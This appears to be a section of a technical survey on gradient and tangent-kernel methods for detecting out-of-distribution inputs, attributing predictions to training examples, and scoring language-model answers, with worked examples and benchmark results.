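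In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe two ways unfamiliar images can differ from the training data, semantic shift and covariate shift. Semantic shift introduces new classes, for example when a classifier of cats and dogs is given a picture of an airplane. Covariate shift changes the appearance but not the correct label, for example when a cartoon cat replaces a photographed one. Most of the tests below use new classes.

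Researchers usually report the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, along with FPR95. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar images. The familiar images are the positives, so this is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, and lower is better. An FPR95 of 55% means the detector misses more than half of the unfamiliar images.

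### GradNorm and the Igoe criticism

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, an early gradient score for this task. GradNorm takes the gradient, with respect to the last layer's weights, of the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the classifier's predicted probabilities. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and a high score indicates a familiar image. The reasoning is that the classifier puts most of its probability on one class when an image is familiar, and a prediction this far from uniform makes the gradient large.

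In GradNorm, a larger gradient indicates a more familiar image, which is the reverse of the gradient-norm score, where it indicates higher uncertainty. The two do not contradict each other, because they differentiate different functions. When Huang and colleagues replaced GradNorm's uniform target with the predicted class, familiar images had the smaller gradients. GradNorm differentiates a divergence instead of an output and sums absolute values instead of squares, so it is not a value of the tangent kernel.

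On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.863 and an average FPR95 of 54.7% across four collections of unfamiliar images. The best competing method, the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits), had an AUROC of 0.827 and an FPR95 of 71.0%. Taking the gradient over all the layers lowered GradNorm's AUROC to 0.811.

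The last-layer version has a simple form. If h(x) is the final hidden state, p₁ to p_C are the probabilities of the C classes, and ‖h(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of h(x), then

GradNorm(x) = ‖h(x)‖₁ × Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|

The first factor is the size of the features and the second is the confidence of the output. With features h = (1, 2) and output probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the factors are 3 and 0.93, and the score is 2.8. Both factors come from the forward pass, so the score can be calculated without computing a gradient. Huang and colleagues derived this formula themselves and found that feature size alone had an AUROC of 0.747 and confidence alone 0.817. The product did better than either, and they saw this as a strength of gradients, which combine the two kinds of information.

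Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, drew the opposite conclusion. If the score is a product of two forward-pass quantities, other combinations of such quantities might do as well or better. They tested this on the six pairings of handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet with the same four unfamiliar collections. The table gives average AUROCs:

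| Score | Six small pairings | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence factor alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy alone | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Feature size × confidence (GradNorm) | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Feature size × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

Multiplying by feature size made detection worse on the small problems but improved it on ImageNet. The best product in the table measured feature size with a different norm, so it was not a gradient norm. It raised the ImageNet figure to 0.917, but Igoe and colleagues chose that norm using the test data and say that the comparison is not entirely fair.

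They also tested a popular explanation for gradient scores, that unfamiliar images produce large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to handle them. If so, gradients from the earlier layers, which extract the features, should help detect unfamiliar images. They computed gradients for each test image together with one training image per class, so that a good fit would require a real mapping from images to classes. The last layer's gradients had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.787 for those of the whole network.

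Igoe and colleagues leave open the possibility that gradients contain other useful information. Their factorisation applies to the length of the last layer's gradient but not to its direction. The final hidden state and the output do not determine the gradients of earlier layers.

### GradPCA

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses the direction of the gradient. The detector is based on the alignment between a trained network's kernel and the labels. In a well-trained classifier, the kernel value tends to be large for two images of the same class and near zero for two images of different classes. A Gram matrix sorted by class therefore has blocks of large values along its diagonal.

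Suppose every cat image has the gradient (3, 0, 0) and every dog image has (0, 3, 0). The Gram matrix of two cats and two dogs has eigenvalues 18, 18, 0 and 0. Adding more cats and dogs would raise the first two eigenvalues but would not add a third direction. Real gradients vary within a class, but if they vary little, the gradients of a classifier with C classes still have about C dominant directions, determined by the average gradient of each class.

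This makes principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, affordable in gradient space. GradPCA works as follows:

1. Average the gradients of the training images in each class, and subtract the overall mean from each class average.
2. Compute the C × C Gram matrix of the centred averages and its eigenvectors.
3. Keep the leading eigenvectors that account for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and convert them into directions in gradient space.
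4. For a test image, subtract the overall mean from its gradient and project the result onto those directions.
5. Divide the length of the projection by the length of the centred gradient.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the centred gradient and the class directions. It is 1 when the gradient lies entirely within them and 0 when it lies entirely outside, and the detector flags low scores. In the example, the overall mean is (1.5, 1.5, 0) and the only remaining class direction runs along (1, −1, 0):

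| Test gradient | After centring | GradPCA score | Noise-free posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | (1.5, −1.5, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 0, 2) | (1.5, −1.5, 2) | 0.73 | 4 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 20) | (0, 0, 20) | 0 | 400 |
| (3, 3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the squared distance from the test gradient to the span of the training gradients. GradPCA measures a similar distance, but as a proportion, so it gives the third and fourth gradients the same score. It also flags the fifth, a mixture of the cat and dog gradients, although the linearised network has no uncertainty about it. The two measures disagree there because centring removes one direction. Losing one direction matters far less with 1,000 classes than with two.

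The default version uses only the last hidden layer's parameters, so it measures only part of the tangent kernel. It also needs a single output to differentiate. Seleznova and colleagues give the default as the largest logit when they describe the algorithm, but as the average logit when they describe the experiments.

#### The guarantee

Seleznova and colleagues prove that some low scores can only come from unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the gradients of all images from the training distribution lie in a certain subspace. If a new image's gradient has a component outside that subspace, and the gradient varies continuously around that image, then the image lies outside the distribution's support, the region where training images can occur.

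A second theorem allows for errors in estimating the directions. Let the true covariance of the gradients have exactly C nonzero eigenvalues, the smallest of which is λ, and let the estimated covariance differ from it by at most ε. The image is then certain to be unfamiliar if the squared score is below

1 − 2ε/(λ − ε)

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.78. Once ε reaches a third of λ, the threshold is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. In practice, ε is unknown. Variation within classes can also spread familiar gradients over more than C directions, which violates the theorem's assumption.

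The guarantee applies only to low scores. An unfamiliar image whose gradient lies within the class directions still gets a high score. If the gradients of familiar images span the entire space, the method cannot detect any unfamiliar images.

#### Results by dataset and pretraining

Seleznova and colleagues tested public networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each collection they used one network trained on it from scratch and one pretrained on a larger set of images and then fine-tuned. GradPCA had the highest average AUROC over these six networks. The table gives three of them, with the AUROC averaged over the unfamiliar collections:

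| Training images | Pretrained | GradPCA | Best competing method | Largest predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 0.940 | 0.954 (kernel PCA) | 0.821 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 0.821 | 0.788 (kernel PCA) | 0.617 |
| ImageNet | No | 0.902 | 0.917 (DICE) | 0.715 |

Kernel PCA here applies a generic similarity function to the network's activations, and DICE removes the less important weights before computing an energy score. Neither uses parameter gradients. The ranking also depends on the metric. On the pretrained ImageNet network, GradPCA had the highest AUROC but accepted 66.2% of unfamiliar images at the FPR95 threshold, compared with 56.1% for kernel PCA.

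The averages combine results that differ widely between unfamiliar collections. On the same network, GradPCA had an AUROC of 0.917 for photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but only 0.716 for scenes from the Places collection. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC ranged from 0.873 for one collection of scenes to 0.992 for textures.

GradPCA's main advantage was consistency. A version of GAIA, which detects irregularities in gradients with respect to the input image, had an AUROC of 0.640 on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network and 0.886 on the one trained from scratch. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, scored 0.813 on the pretrained network but 0.210, far below chance, on the other. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that methods that model the structure of familiar data, such as GradPCA, work better with pretrained features, while methods that detect abnormal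 behaviour work better on networks trained from scratch.

This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The pretrained and unpretrained networks also differ in depth, and most methods, including GradPCA, did worse on the pretrained ImageNet network than on the other ImageNet network. GradPCA requires class labels, and Seleznova and colleagues note that it relies on a structure that arises in classification.

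### TULiP

*TULiP* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a thought experiment. Suppose someone changes a network's outputs slightly before training ends, by at most α at any input, and then lets training continue. If this could move the final prediction for a test image far from its original value, the training data do not determine that prediction well.

Zhang and colleagues analyse a linearised network, whose kernel stays fixed. They assume that the loss is smooth and that the original and disturbed networks end up within β of each other on every training input. The final predictions at a test input z then differ by at most

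C × minₓ ‖g(z) − g(x)‖ + 2α + β

where the minimum is over the training inputs x. The proof compares z with one training input. The two networks nearly agree at x, and a training step can change their disagreement at z differently from their disagreement at x only if the kernel treats the two inputs differently. If their gradients are close, it treats them almost alike.

For a single output, the squared distance between the gradients is K(z, z) + K(x, x) − 2K(z, x). In the straight-line model with training inputs 1 and 2, the distance from the nearest training gradient is 0.5 at the test input 1.5, and it is 2 at the test input −1. The first term of the bound is therefore four times as large at −1 as at 1.5.

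The constant C grows exponentially with the remaining training time because the proof allows the disagreement on the training inputs to grow, although training normally reduces it. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of how far a prediction would move, but it can still be used to rank test inputs because C is the same for all of them.

#### Estimating the bound without training data

Finding the nearest training gradient would require the training data. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by replacing the minimum with an average, under an additional assumption that z is not too far from the training set. Each of the three parts of the squared distance then has a substitute:

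- **K(z, z):** Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to every parameter and measure the squared change in the logits, averaged over ten noisy copies. For small noise, this is the noise variance times K(z, z), summed over the outputs.
- **K(x, x):** Use the average of the same quantity over a small validation set of familiar images.
- **K(z, x):** Move the parameters 4% further along the line from their average starting values to their trained values, and measure how much the logits at z change. The total parameter change during training is a weighted sum of training gradients, so a large response suggests that g(z) overlaps with them.

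The method needs only forward passes, so it never computes a gradient explicitly.

TULiP rescales the ten noisy outputs so that their variance matches the estimated bound, converts them to probabilities and averages them. The final score is the entropy of this average, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

#### Results on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues used OpenOOD, a public benchmark that separates unfamiliar collections into "near" ones, which resemble the training images, and "far" ones. The most informative comparison is with the entropy of the unmodified network's prediction, because it isolates the effect of the perturbations. The table gives AUROCs:

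| Training images | Near, plain entropy | Near, TULiP | Far, plain entropy | Far, TULiP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.908 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.836 | 0.838 | 0.905 | 0.911 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.862 | 0.889 |

TULiP had a higher AUROC than plain entropy every time, by 0.002 to 0.026. On near images, its AUROC was the highest of all the methods for three of the four training sets and the fourth highest for CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 was slightly worse than plain entropy's.

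Other methods did better than TULiP on far images. ASH, which prunes activations in a late layer, reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the full ImageNet task. But it fell to 0.299 on a network of the same design trained with a newer recipe. On that network, TULiP reached 0.744 and a simple score based on the largest logit reached 0.765.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the estimated bound without the entropy step. Without the third term, the bound ranks images by K(z, z), the gradient-norm score for logits, which was only slightly larger for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Adding the third term raised the AUROC on far images by more than 15 percentage points, so most of the bound's ability to detect them came from the response to the further parameter change.

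### Whether GradPCA and TULiP answer the criticism

GradPCA avoids the problem that Igoe and colleagues found in GradNorm. It divides by the length of the centred gradient, which removes most of the effect of feature size, and it differentiates a logit, which keeps the predicted probability out of the formula. GradPCA's success therefore cannot be due to feature size and predicted probability alone.

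But Igoe and colleagues also asked whether gradients are necessary, and the evidence is mixed. A hidden layer's gradient depends partly on the activations entering the layer, so the activations may already contain much of the information GradPCA uses. Kernel PCA on activations did better than GradPCA on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network and worse on both ImageNet networks. The two methods also differ in their similarity functions and use of labels, so a cleaner test would apply the same class-mean procedure to the activations and the gradients of one layer.

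TULiP answers the criticism less fully because its final score is an entropy, which includes output confidence by design. It does slightly better than plain entropy, which shows that the perturbations add something beyond confidence.

That gain could still come from the size of the logits. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation layers, making every weight 4% larger multiplies the logits by 1.04 once for each layer. The change in the logits is then proportional to the logits, and TULiP's third term measures the size of the logits. The tested networks have biases and normalisation layers, so this relation is approximate at best. A comparison with logit size would still show how much of the gain logit size explains. Neither GradPCA nor TULiP has been compared with the product of feature size and energy that beat GradNorm.

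### Unfamiliarity, uncertainty and error

Li and colleagues object to any method that detects unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar ones. Such a classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, but its training doesn't require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane a dog with high confidence if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats.

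They demonstrated this with a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. When they showed it dogs, the network, which had never needed to tell dogs from cats, produced heavily overlapping features for the two. A standard detector, which measures the distance from the features of the training classes, had an AUROC of 0.537.

A network's final features may lack the information needed to detect some unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final features of four ImageNet networks to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The classifier was given labelled examples of both, which no real detector has, but it still could not clearly separate the harder collections. In other cases the information is present but hard to use. Selecting the most useful feature directions for each unfamiliar collection raised the detector's AUROC by more than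 ten percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

The same problem could affect GradPCA, because the alignment it uses comes from the training labels. If a network treats a dog as a cat in every layer that the score uses, the dog's gradient will lie along the cat direction. Seleznova and colleagues argue that this is less likely with gradients than with activations, because gradients have many more entries and an unfamiliar input would have to match all of them. GradPCA's results support this for some collections, but they don't include a test like the one with dogs.

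A related objection, from Grünefeld and colleagues, is that missing an unfamiliar input need not be a fault in an uncertainty score. A two-class model with logit 2x puts their example of a linear classifier into numbers. It has a weight of 2, a bias of 0 and a boundary at x = 0:

| Input | Probability | Gradient-norm score, logit | Gradient-norm score, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 0.048 |
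| 5 | 0.99995 | 26 | 0.00000005 |

If the training data lie near 0.5, the input 5 is unfamiliar. Only the logit score flags it, but the probability score correctly reflects that small parameter changes hardly affect the predicted probability there. Neither score measures whether the prediction is correct.

The tests are still useful for deciding which inputs to withhold. When an image belongs to a class the network has never seen, every answer the network can give is wrong, so flagging the image prevents an error whatever the score measures. This reasoning does not apply when only the appearance of a familiar class changes, since a network may correctly classify a cartoon cat.

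The tests are also stronger evidence for GradPCA than for TULiP, because they directly measure detection, the task for which Seleznova and colleagues present GradPCA. Zhang and colleagues present TULiP as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, for which detection is only indirect evidence. They tested the estimate more directly on a small regression problem with an infinitely wide network, where TULiP's bound followed the variance of an exact ensemble.

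The tests can favour a score that is worse at finding errors, because they count every familiar image as one to accept, including those the network misclassifies. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on familiar images, and a score gives one high value to every misclassified or unfamiliar image and one low value to everything else. This score identifies every error, but its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images is only 0.9. A score that separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly but misses every error on the familiar ones would get 1.

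## Tracing a prediction to training examples and learned features

Detection scores reduce the kernel to one number per input, but the kernel also links each new input to every training example separately. Researchers use these links to explain individual predictions, which is called data attribution. Such an explanation might reveal a mistake that an uncertainty score misses, for example by tracing a prediction to a mislabeled training example.

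### Predictions as sums over training examples

When the kernel stays fixed and the starting outputs are zero, training converges to kernel regression, and the prediction at x is the sum of αᵢK(x, xᵢ) over the training examples. Each example contributes one term, which is large if the example resembles x under the kernel and has a large weight αᵢ in the fit.

Take a linear model with three parameters and training examples A, B and C, whose gradients are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each example has a kernel value of 2 with itself and 1 with each of the others. All three should have the label +1, but C has the label −1 by mistake. The new input has gradient (0, 1, 2):

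| Example | Label | Kernel value with new input | Weight | Term | Prediction without the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1 |
| B | +1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −2 |
| C | −1 | 3 | −1.25 | −3.75 | 1 |

The terms add up to −1.5. With the correct label on C, the prediction would be +1.5. The noise-free kernel posterior variance is zero in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the labels and the three gradients span every parameter direction. But C has by far the largest term, and anyone who checks that example will find the wrong label.

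An example's term differs from the effect of removing the example, because the model refits and the other weights change. Removing C moves the prediction by 2.5, not 3.75. Removing A raises the prediction from −1.5 to −1, even though A's term is positive and dropping that term alone would lower the prediction. An explanation can therefore report either an example's share of the current prediction or the change that removing it would cause.

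### Surrogate models

Engel and colleagues explain a prediction by assigning each training example a share of it. A real network is not exactly a kernel regression, so they fit a surrogate to the network's training data. For each class, the surrogate adds a constant to a weighted sum of the trained network's cosine-normalised tangent kernel values, with one term per training example. The terms and the constant add up exactly to the surrogate's output, but they explain the network only as far as the surrogate behaves like it.

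Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how closely the surrogate and the network agree in ranking test inputs by the probability each model gives the correct class. A τ of 0.70 means the models put 85% of all pairs of test inputs in the same order. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, and the surrogate's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the network's.

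They also compared kernels on two networks: an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and BERT-base, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. "Shared mistakes" measures how often the surrogate and the network misclassify the same inputs in the same way:

| Kernel | Image classifier, τ | Shared mistakes | BERT-base, τ | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent, normalised | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
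| Tangent, normalised and randomly projected | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Tangent, not normalised | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Hidden states from several layers | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Final hidden state | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The normalised tangent kernel tracked the networks' confidence best, but the kernel built from the hidden states of several layers reproduced more of both networks' mistakes, so these results do not favour the tangent kernel for explaining errors. Random projection cut the computation for BERT-base from 1,200 hours to 22 minutes with little loss of fidelity.

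Looking only at the largest terms can be misleading, because in every case that Engel and colleagues plotted, the prediction came from many small terms rather than a few dominant examples. They attribute this partly to the normalisation, which evens out the contributions.

### TRAK and the retraining test

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate the effect of removing examples instead. The method works as follows:

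1. Compute the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)) for each example, where p is the probability of the correct class.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which makes it much shorter but approximately preserves inner products.
3. Treat the shortened gradients as the inputs of a logistic regression, and apply a standard approximation for the effect of leaving out one example.
4. Average the results over several networks trained on random subsets of the data.
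5. Shrink all the scores towards zero, so that the smallest disappear.

For a single network, the score of training example i before the last two steps is

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(x) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients of the new input and the training example, and Φ contains the shortened gradients of all the training examples as rows. Without the inverse, the first part would approximate the tangent kernel. The inverse corrects for overlap between examples, as it does in the kernel posterior variance.

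The factor 1 − pᵢ is close to zero for any example that the network fits confidently, including mislabelled examples it has memorised. Averaging over networks trained on different subsets reduces this problem, because some of them never trained on the example. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) points to another assumption, that retraining moves the parameters so little that the linear approximation stays accurate.

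Park and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. To predict an output for a given half, they added up the scores of the examples in it. The result of the test is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over 2,000 held-out examples:

| Task | TRAK | Gradient similarity (TracIn) | Regression on retrained models |
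|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 (20 networks) | 0.06 | 0.20 (5,000 networks) |
| ImageNet | 0.19 (100 networks) | 0.01 | 0.14 (30,000 networks) |
| Matching questions to answers, BERT-base | 0.42 (10 networks) | 0.08 | 0.34 (20,000 networks) |

The regression method in the last column estimates its scores from thousands of retrained models, and it can outperform TRAK with even more of them. In 2023 these results were a large advance for the amount of computation used. But a correlation of 0.27 is too low to trust the ranking of training examples for any one prediction.

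### Newer results on language models

Since then, the best scores on retraining tests have come from methods that follow the whole of training. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiate through every training step to find how an output depends on the weight of each training example. They also fix the starting parameters and the data order, so the method explains one particular model rather than the average of many possible ones. When they removed random 1% subsets of the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97 after fine-tuning on instructions, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

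Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They checked the predictions against 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few stages of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Final gradients and curvature | 0.26 |
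| TrackStar | Compressed final gradients and curvature | 0.18 |

This order fits the theory, since the final gradients contain no record of the training history. But MAGIC needs the training run itself, so when developers release only a finished model, other people can apply the method to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training.

Retraining large models hundreds of times is impractical, so *LoRIF* (2026) uses the tail-patch score, which needs less compute. It takes one gradient step on the highest-scoring training examples and measures how much the probability of the target text rises. For plain gradient descent, the tangent kernel predicts this rise to first order, so the score favours methods that resemble the kernel and gives little direct evidence about the original training. *LoRIF* nevertheless reports that the score and the retraining test agree closely across attribution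 methods, except for one based on hidden-state similarity.

According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), LoRIF extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters. *Follow the Gradient* drops the curvature correction, arguing that only the order of the scores matters for its purpose. But the correction can change that order, so dropping it needs supporting evidence in each application. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering data selection, filtering of toxic or biased text, and factual attribution, found that no method was best on every task.

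### Reading features from eigenvectors

The kernel can also reveal structure across many inputs. Each eigenvector of its Gram matrix has one entry per input, so researchers can compare it with any property that varies across the inputs. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tested whether the leading eigenvectors of trained networks' kernels match the features the networks use.

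The original version of the paper began with a "toy model of superposition", a small network that compresses 50 synthetic features into 10 or 40 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. Superposition means storing more features than there are units by letting them overlap. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th, matching the number of true features. Lin compared the leading eigenvectors with each feature's values on 500 training points and found that eigenvectors and features matched almost one to one, with or without superposition. However, the match required adjusting how strongly the kernel weights the more important features. With the weighting that follows from the theory, mainly the important features were visible.

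The next test used a network that adds two numbers modulo 29, as on a clock with 29 hours. The network is known to solve the problem with sine and cosine waves. Its kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. The first group's eigenvectors spanned waves in each separate number, although Lin had to rotate them to recover the individual waves. The second group's eigenvectors matched waves in the sum and difference of the numbers. This second group appeared when the network suddenly began to answer new examples correctly, after it had already memorised the training examples.

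The first group was present before training. Lin traces it to the way the network receives its inputs, which makes the first layer's kernel zero unless two pairs of numbers share an entry. An eigenvector can therefore match a useful feature that the network has not learned. The second group is better evidence of learning because it emerged as the network became able to generalise.

A later version of the paper adds the language model Gemma-3-270M. Lin took 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories and looked for eigenvectors that track the grammar of the model's next word. For each of 14 grammatical properties, Lin chose the best eigenvector on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The eigenvectors had a higher AUROC than principal components of the layers' activations on 13 of the properties, including nouns (0.994 versus 0.964) and plurals (0.799 versus 0.718).

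This comparison does not show that gradients were needed. Lin used one weight matrix per layer and shows that, in a one-layer transformer, that matrix's contribution to the kernel is the Gram matrix of the activations entering it, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the input. Gemma's later layers complicate this relation, but the principal components of those activations would still be a fairer baseline. Lin also calls the results correlational because no experiment altered the model along an eigenvector to test whether its behaviour changed.

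### The loss kernel

A gradient describes only very small parameter changes. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, instead sample many parameter settings around the trained one, favouring those with a low training loss, and record the loss on each example at each setting. The loss kernel of two examples z and z′ is the covariance of their losses:

L(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; θ), ℓ(z′; θ)]

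A large positive value means that the same perturbations tend to raise the loss on both examples.

A simple case shows how this relates to the tangent kernel. Take a linearised network with the loss ½(f − y)², and perturb every parameter with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². If the network's errors on the two examples are e and e′, and their tangent-kernel value is K, then

L = σ²ee′K + ½σ⁴K²

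If the errors are large compared with the changes that the noise causes, the first term dominates and the loss kernel is the tangent kernel K multiplied by the errors and σ². If the network fits both examples exactly, only the second term remains and the loss kernel depends on K², so it no longer shows whether an update that raises one output would raise or lower the other.

In the actual method, favoring low loss also restricts movement in directions that the training data constrain. The two kernels therefore agree, apart from the error factors, only if the perturbations are small, the network is nearly linear over them, and the term that keeps samples close to the trained parameters outweighs the curvature of the loss.

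Adam and colleagues first tested a small transformer trained on both modular addition and modular division. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. On ImageNet, the images most correlated with a given image tended to belong to related categories, such as other kinds of animal. Sampling farther from the trained parameters grouped images more by colour, while sampling closer to them grouped images more by category.

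They excluded same-label pairs from the neighbour search because noise in the final layer makes the losses of such images rise and fall together. This effect is so strong that they could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network. They warn that gradient-based similarities have the same problem.

They also gave 1,000 ImageNet training images wrong labels and trained a network until it converged. The variance of each image's loss, which is the loss kernel of an example with itself, separated mislabelled images from the rest with an AUROC of 0.958. Because the loss is computed from the label, this variance can respond to a wrong label but cannot detect a wrong answer to a new question, where the correct answer is unknown.

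### From explanation to error detection

In the three-example calculation, inspecting the training data exposed an error that the variance did not reveal. This works on a real network only if a few examples account for much of the prediction. Park and colleagues shrink small scores to zero because earlier retraining experiments found that each prediction often depends on only a few examples, while Engel and colleagues found contributions spread over the whole training set. They may both be right, because Park and colleagues measure the effect of removing examples, while Engel and colleagues measure each example's share of the prediction.

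The reviewer must also be able to recognize the fault in an example. A cat labelled as a dog is easy to spot, but a reviewer may share a popular misconception and miss the error.

Examples that look irrelevant are not a reliable sign that an attribution method is wrong. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short abstracts and selected facts that it answered correctly only after fine-tuning. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that attribution benchmarks can test either the effect of retraining without the selected examples or the retrieval of relevant ones. In this experiment, the two tests favored different methods. An ordinary text search was much better than TRAK at finding abstracts that state the fact, but removing the abstracts that TRAK selected lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for those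 from the text search and 12% for those annotated as stating the fact.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine several facts or copy a pattern. For example, it may learn from a sentence about Bulgarians that people from Korea are called Koreans. Correct answers can therefore depend on training examples that seem unrelated, and a reviewer who rejected every answer that did so would reject many correct ones.

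Engel and colleagues ran the closest test of error detection, using deliberately corrupted data. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to one chosen class. The trained network then tended to assign that class to any image with a square. For each test image, they found the five most similar training images under the kernel and flagged the test image if at least three were corrupted. With the normalised tangent kernel, this method flagged every corrupted test image, and 99.99% of its flags were correct.

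Hidden states from several layers did almost as well, so the task did not require gradients. The final hidden state alone failed, with fewer than 2% of its flags correct. The test was also easier than finding natural errors, because all the corrupted images had the same conspicuous mark and the researchers already knew which training images they had altered.

None of these studies tested whether inspecting the supporting examples distinguishes wrong predictions from right ones when the variance is low. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) reports that earlier work evaluated attribution scores on hallucination detection, among other applications, but such an evaluation can be done without inspecting examples or selecting low-variance predictions.

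Attribution is more clearly useful once someone has identified the bad outputs. Quirke and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced a fine-tuned model's harmful behaviour to its training data. Filtering out that data reduced the behaviour at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text. The researchers had first used a separate language model to grade the outputs and detect the failures, and they used attribution only to explain them.

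## Parameter-gradient scores and wrong answers in language models

Attribution can help explain a bad answer once someone has found it, but finding bad answers requires scoring every answer. Grünefeld and colleagues tested the gradient norm as a score on questions with known answers. Other researchers have used the directions of gradients instead of their lengths, or applied the Laplace approximation to the small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a model.

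### Scoring a whole answer

For an answer of T tokens, Grünefeld and colleagues average the probabilities of the selected tokens and take the squared length of the average's gradient. If gₜ is the gradient of the probability of token t, the score is

‖(1/T) Σₜ gₜ‖² = (1/T²) (Σₜ ‖gₜ‖² + Σₜ≠ₛ gₜ · gₛ)

The first sum contains each token's own gradient-norm score. The second contains the cross-terms, which are tangent-kernel values between pairs of tokens in the same answer. A cross-term is positive when the two tokens' gradients reinforce each other. Including the cross-terms takes no extra computation, since one backward pass gives the gradient of the average, whereas scoring the tokens separately takes T passes.

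The cross-terms also determine how the score depends on the answer's length. Suppose every token's gradient has a squared norm of 4. If the gradients all point in the same direction, the score is 4 for an answer of any length. If they are perpendicular, the cross-terms are zero and the score is 4/T, which is 2 for two tokens and 0.2 for twenty. Grünefeld and colleagues write that the sequence score coincides with the average of separate token scores when the cross-terms are negligible, but in that case it equals the average divided by T. A long answer can therefore score lower than a short one even if the model is no more certain of it.

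Because the score is computed from gradients of probabilities, very improbable tokens also contribute little. In a choice between two tokens, the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is the same for a probability of 0.01 as for 0.99. A score based on confidence would be low in the first case and high in the second.

Grünefeld and colleagues pair the gradient norm with an aleatoric score, the average of p(1 − p) over the tokens. The aleatoric score uses only the output probabilities, so it does not involve the tangent kernel.

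### Results on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA

The researchers tested low-precision versions of Llama 2 (seven billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (three billion), OLMo (one billion) and the larger Phi-4. They used two benchmarks. TriviaQA contains factual questions with one clear answer, such as the title of Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. A language model judged an answer correct if it meant the same as one of the reference answers.

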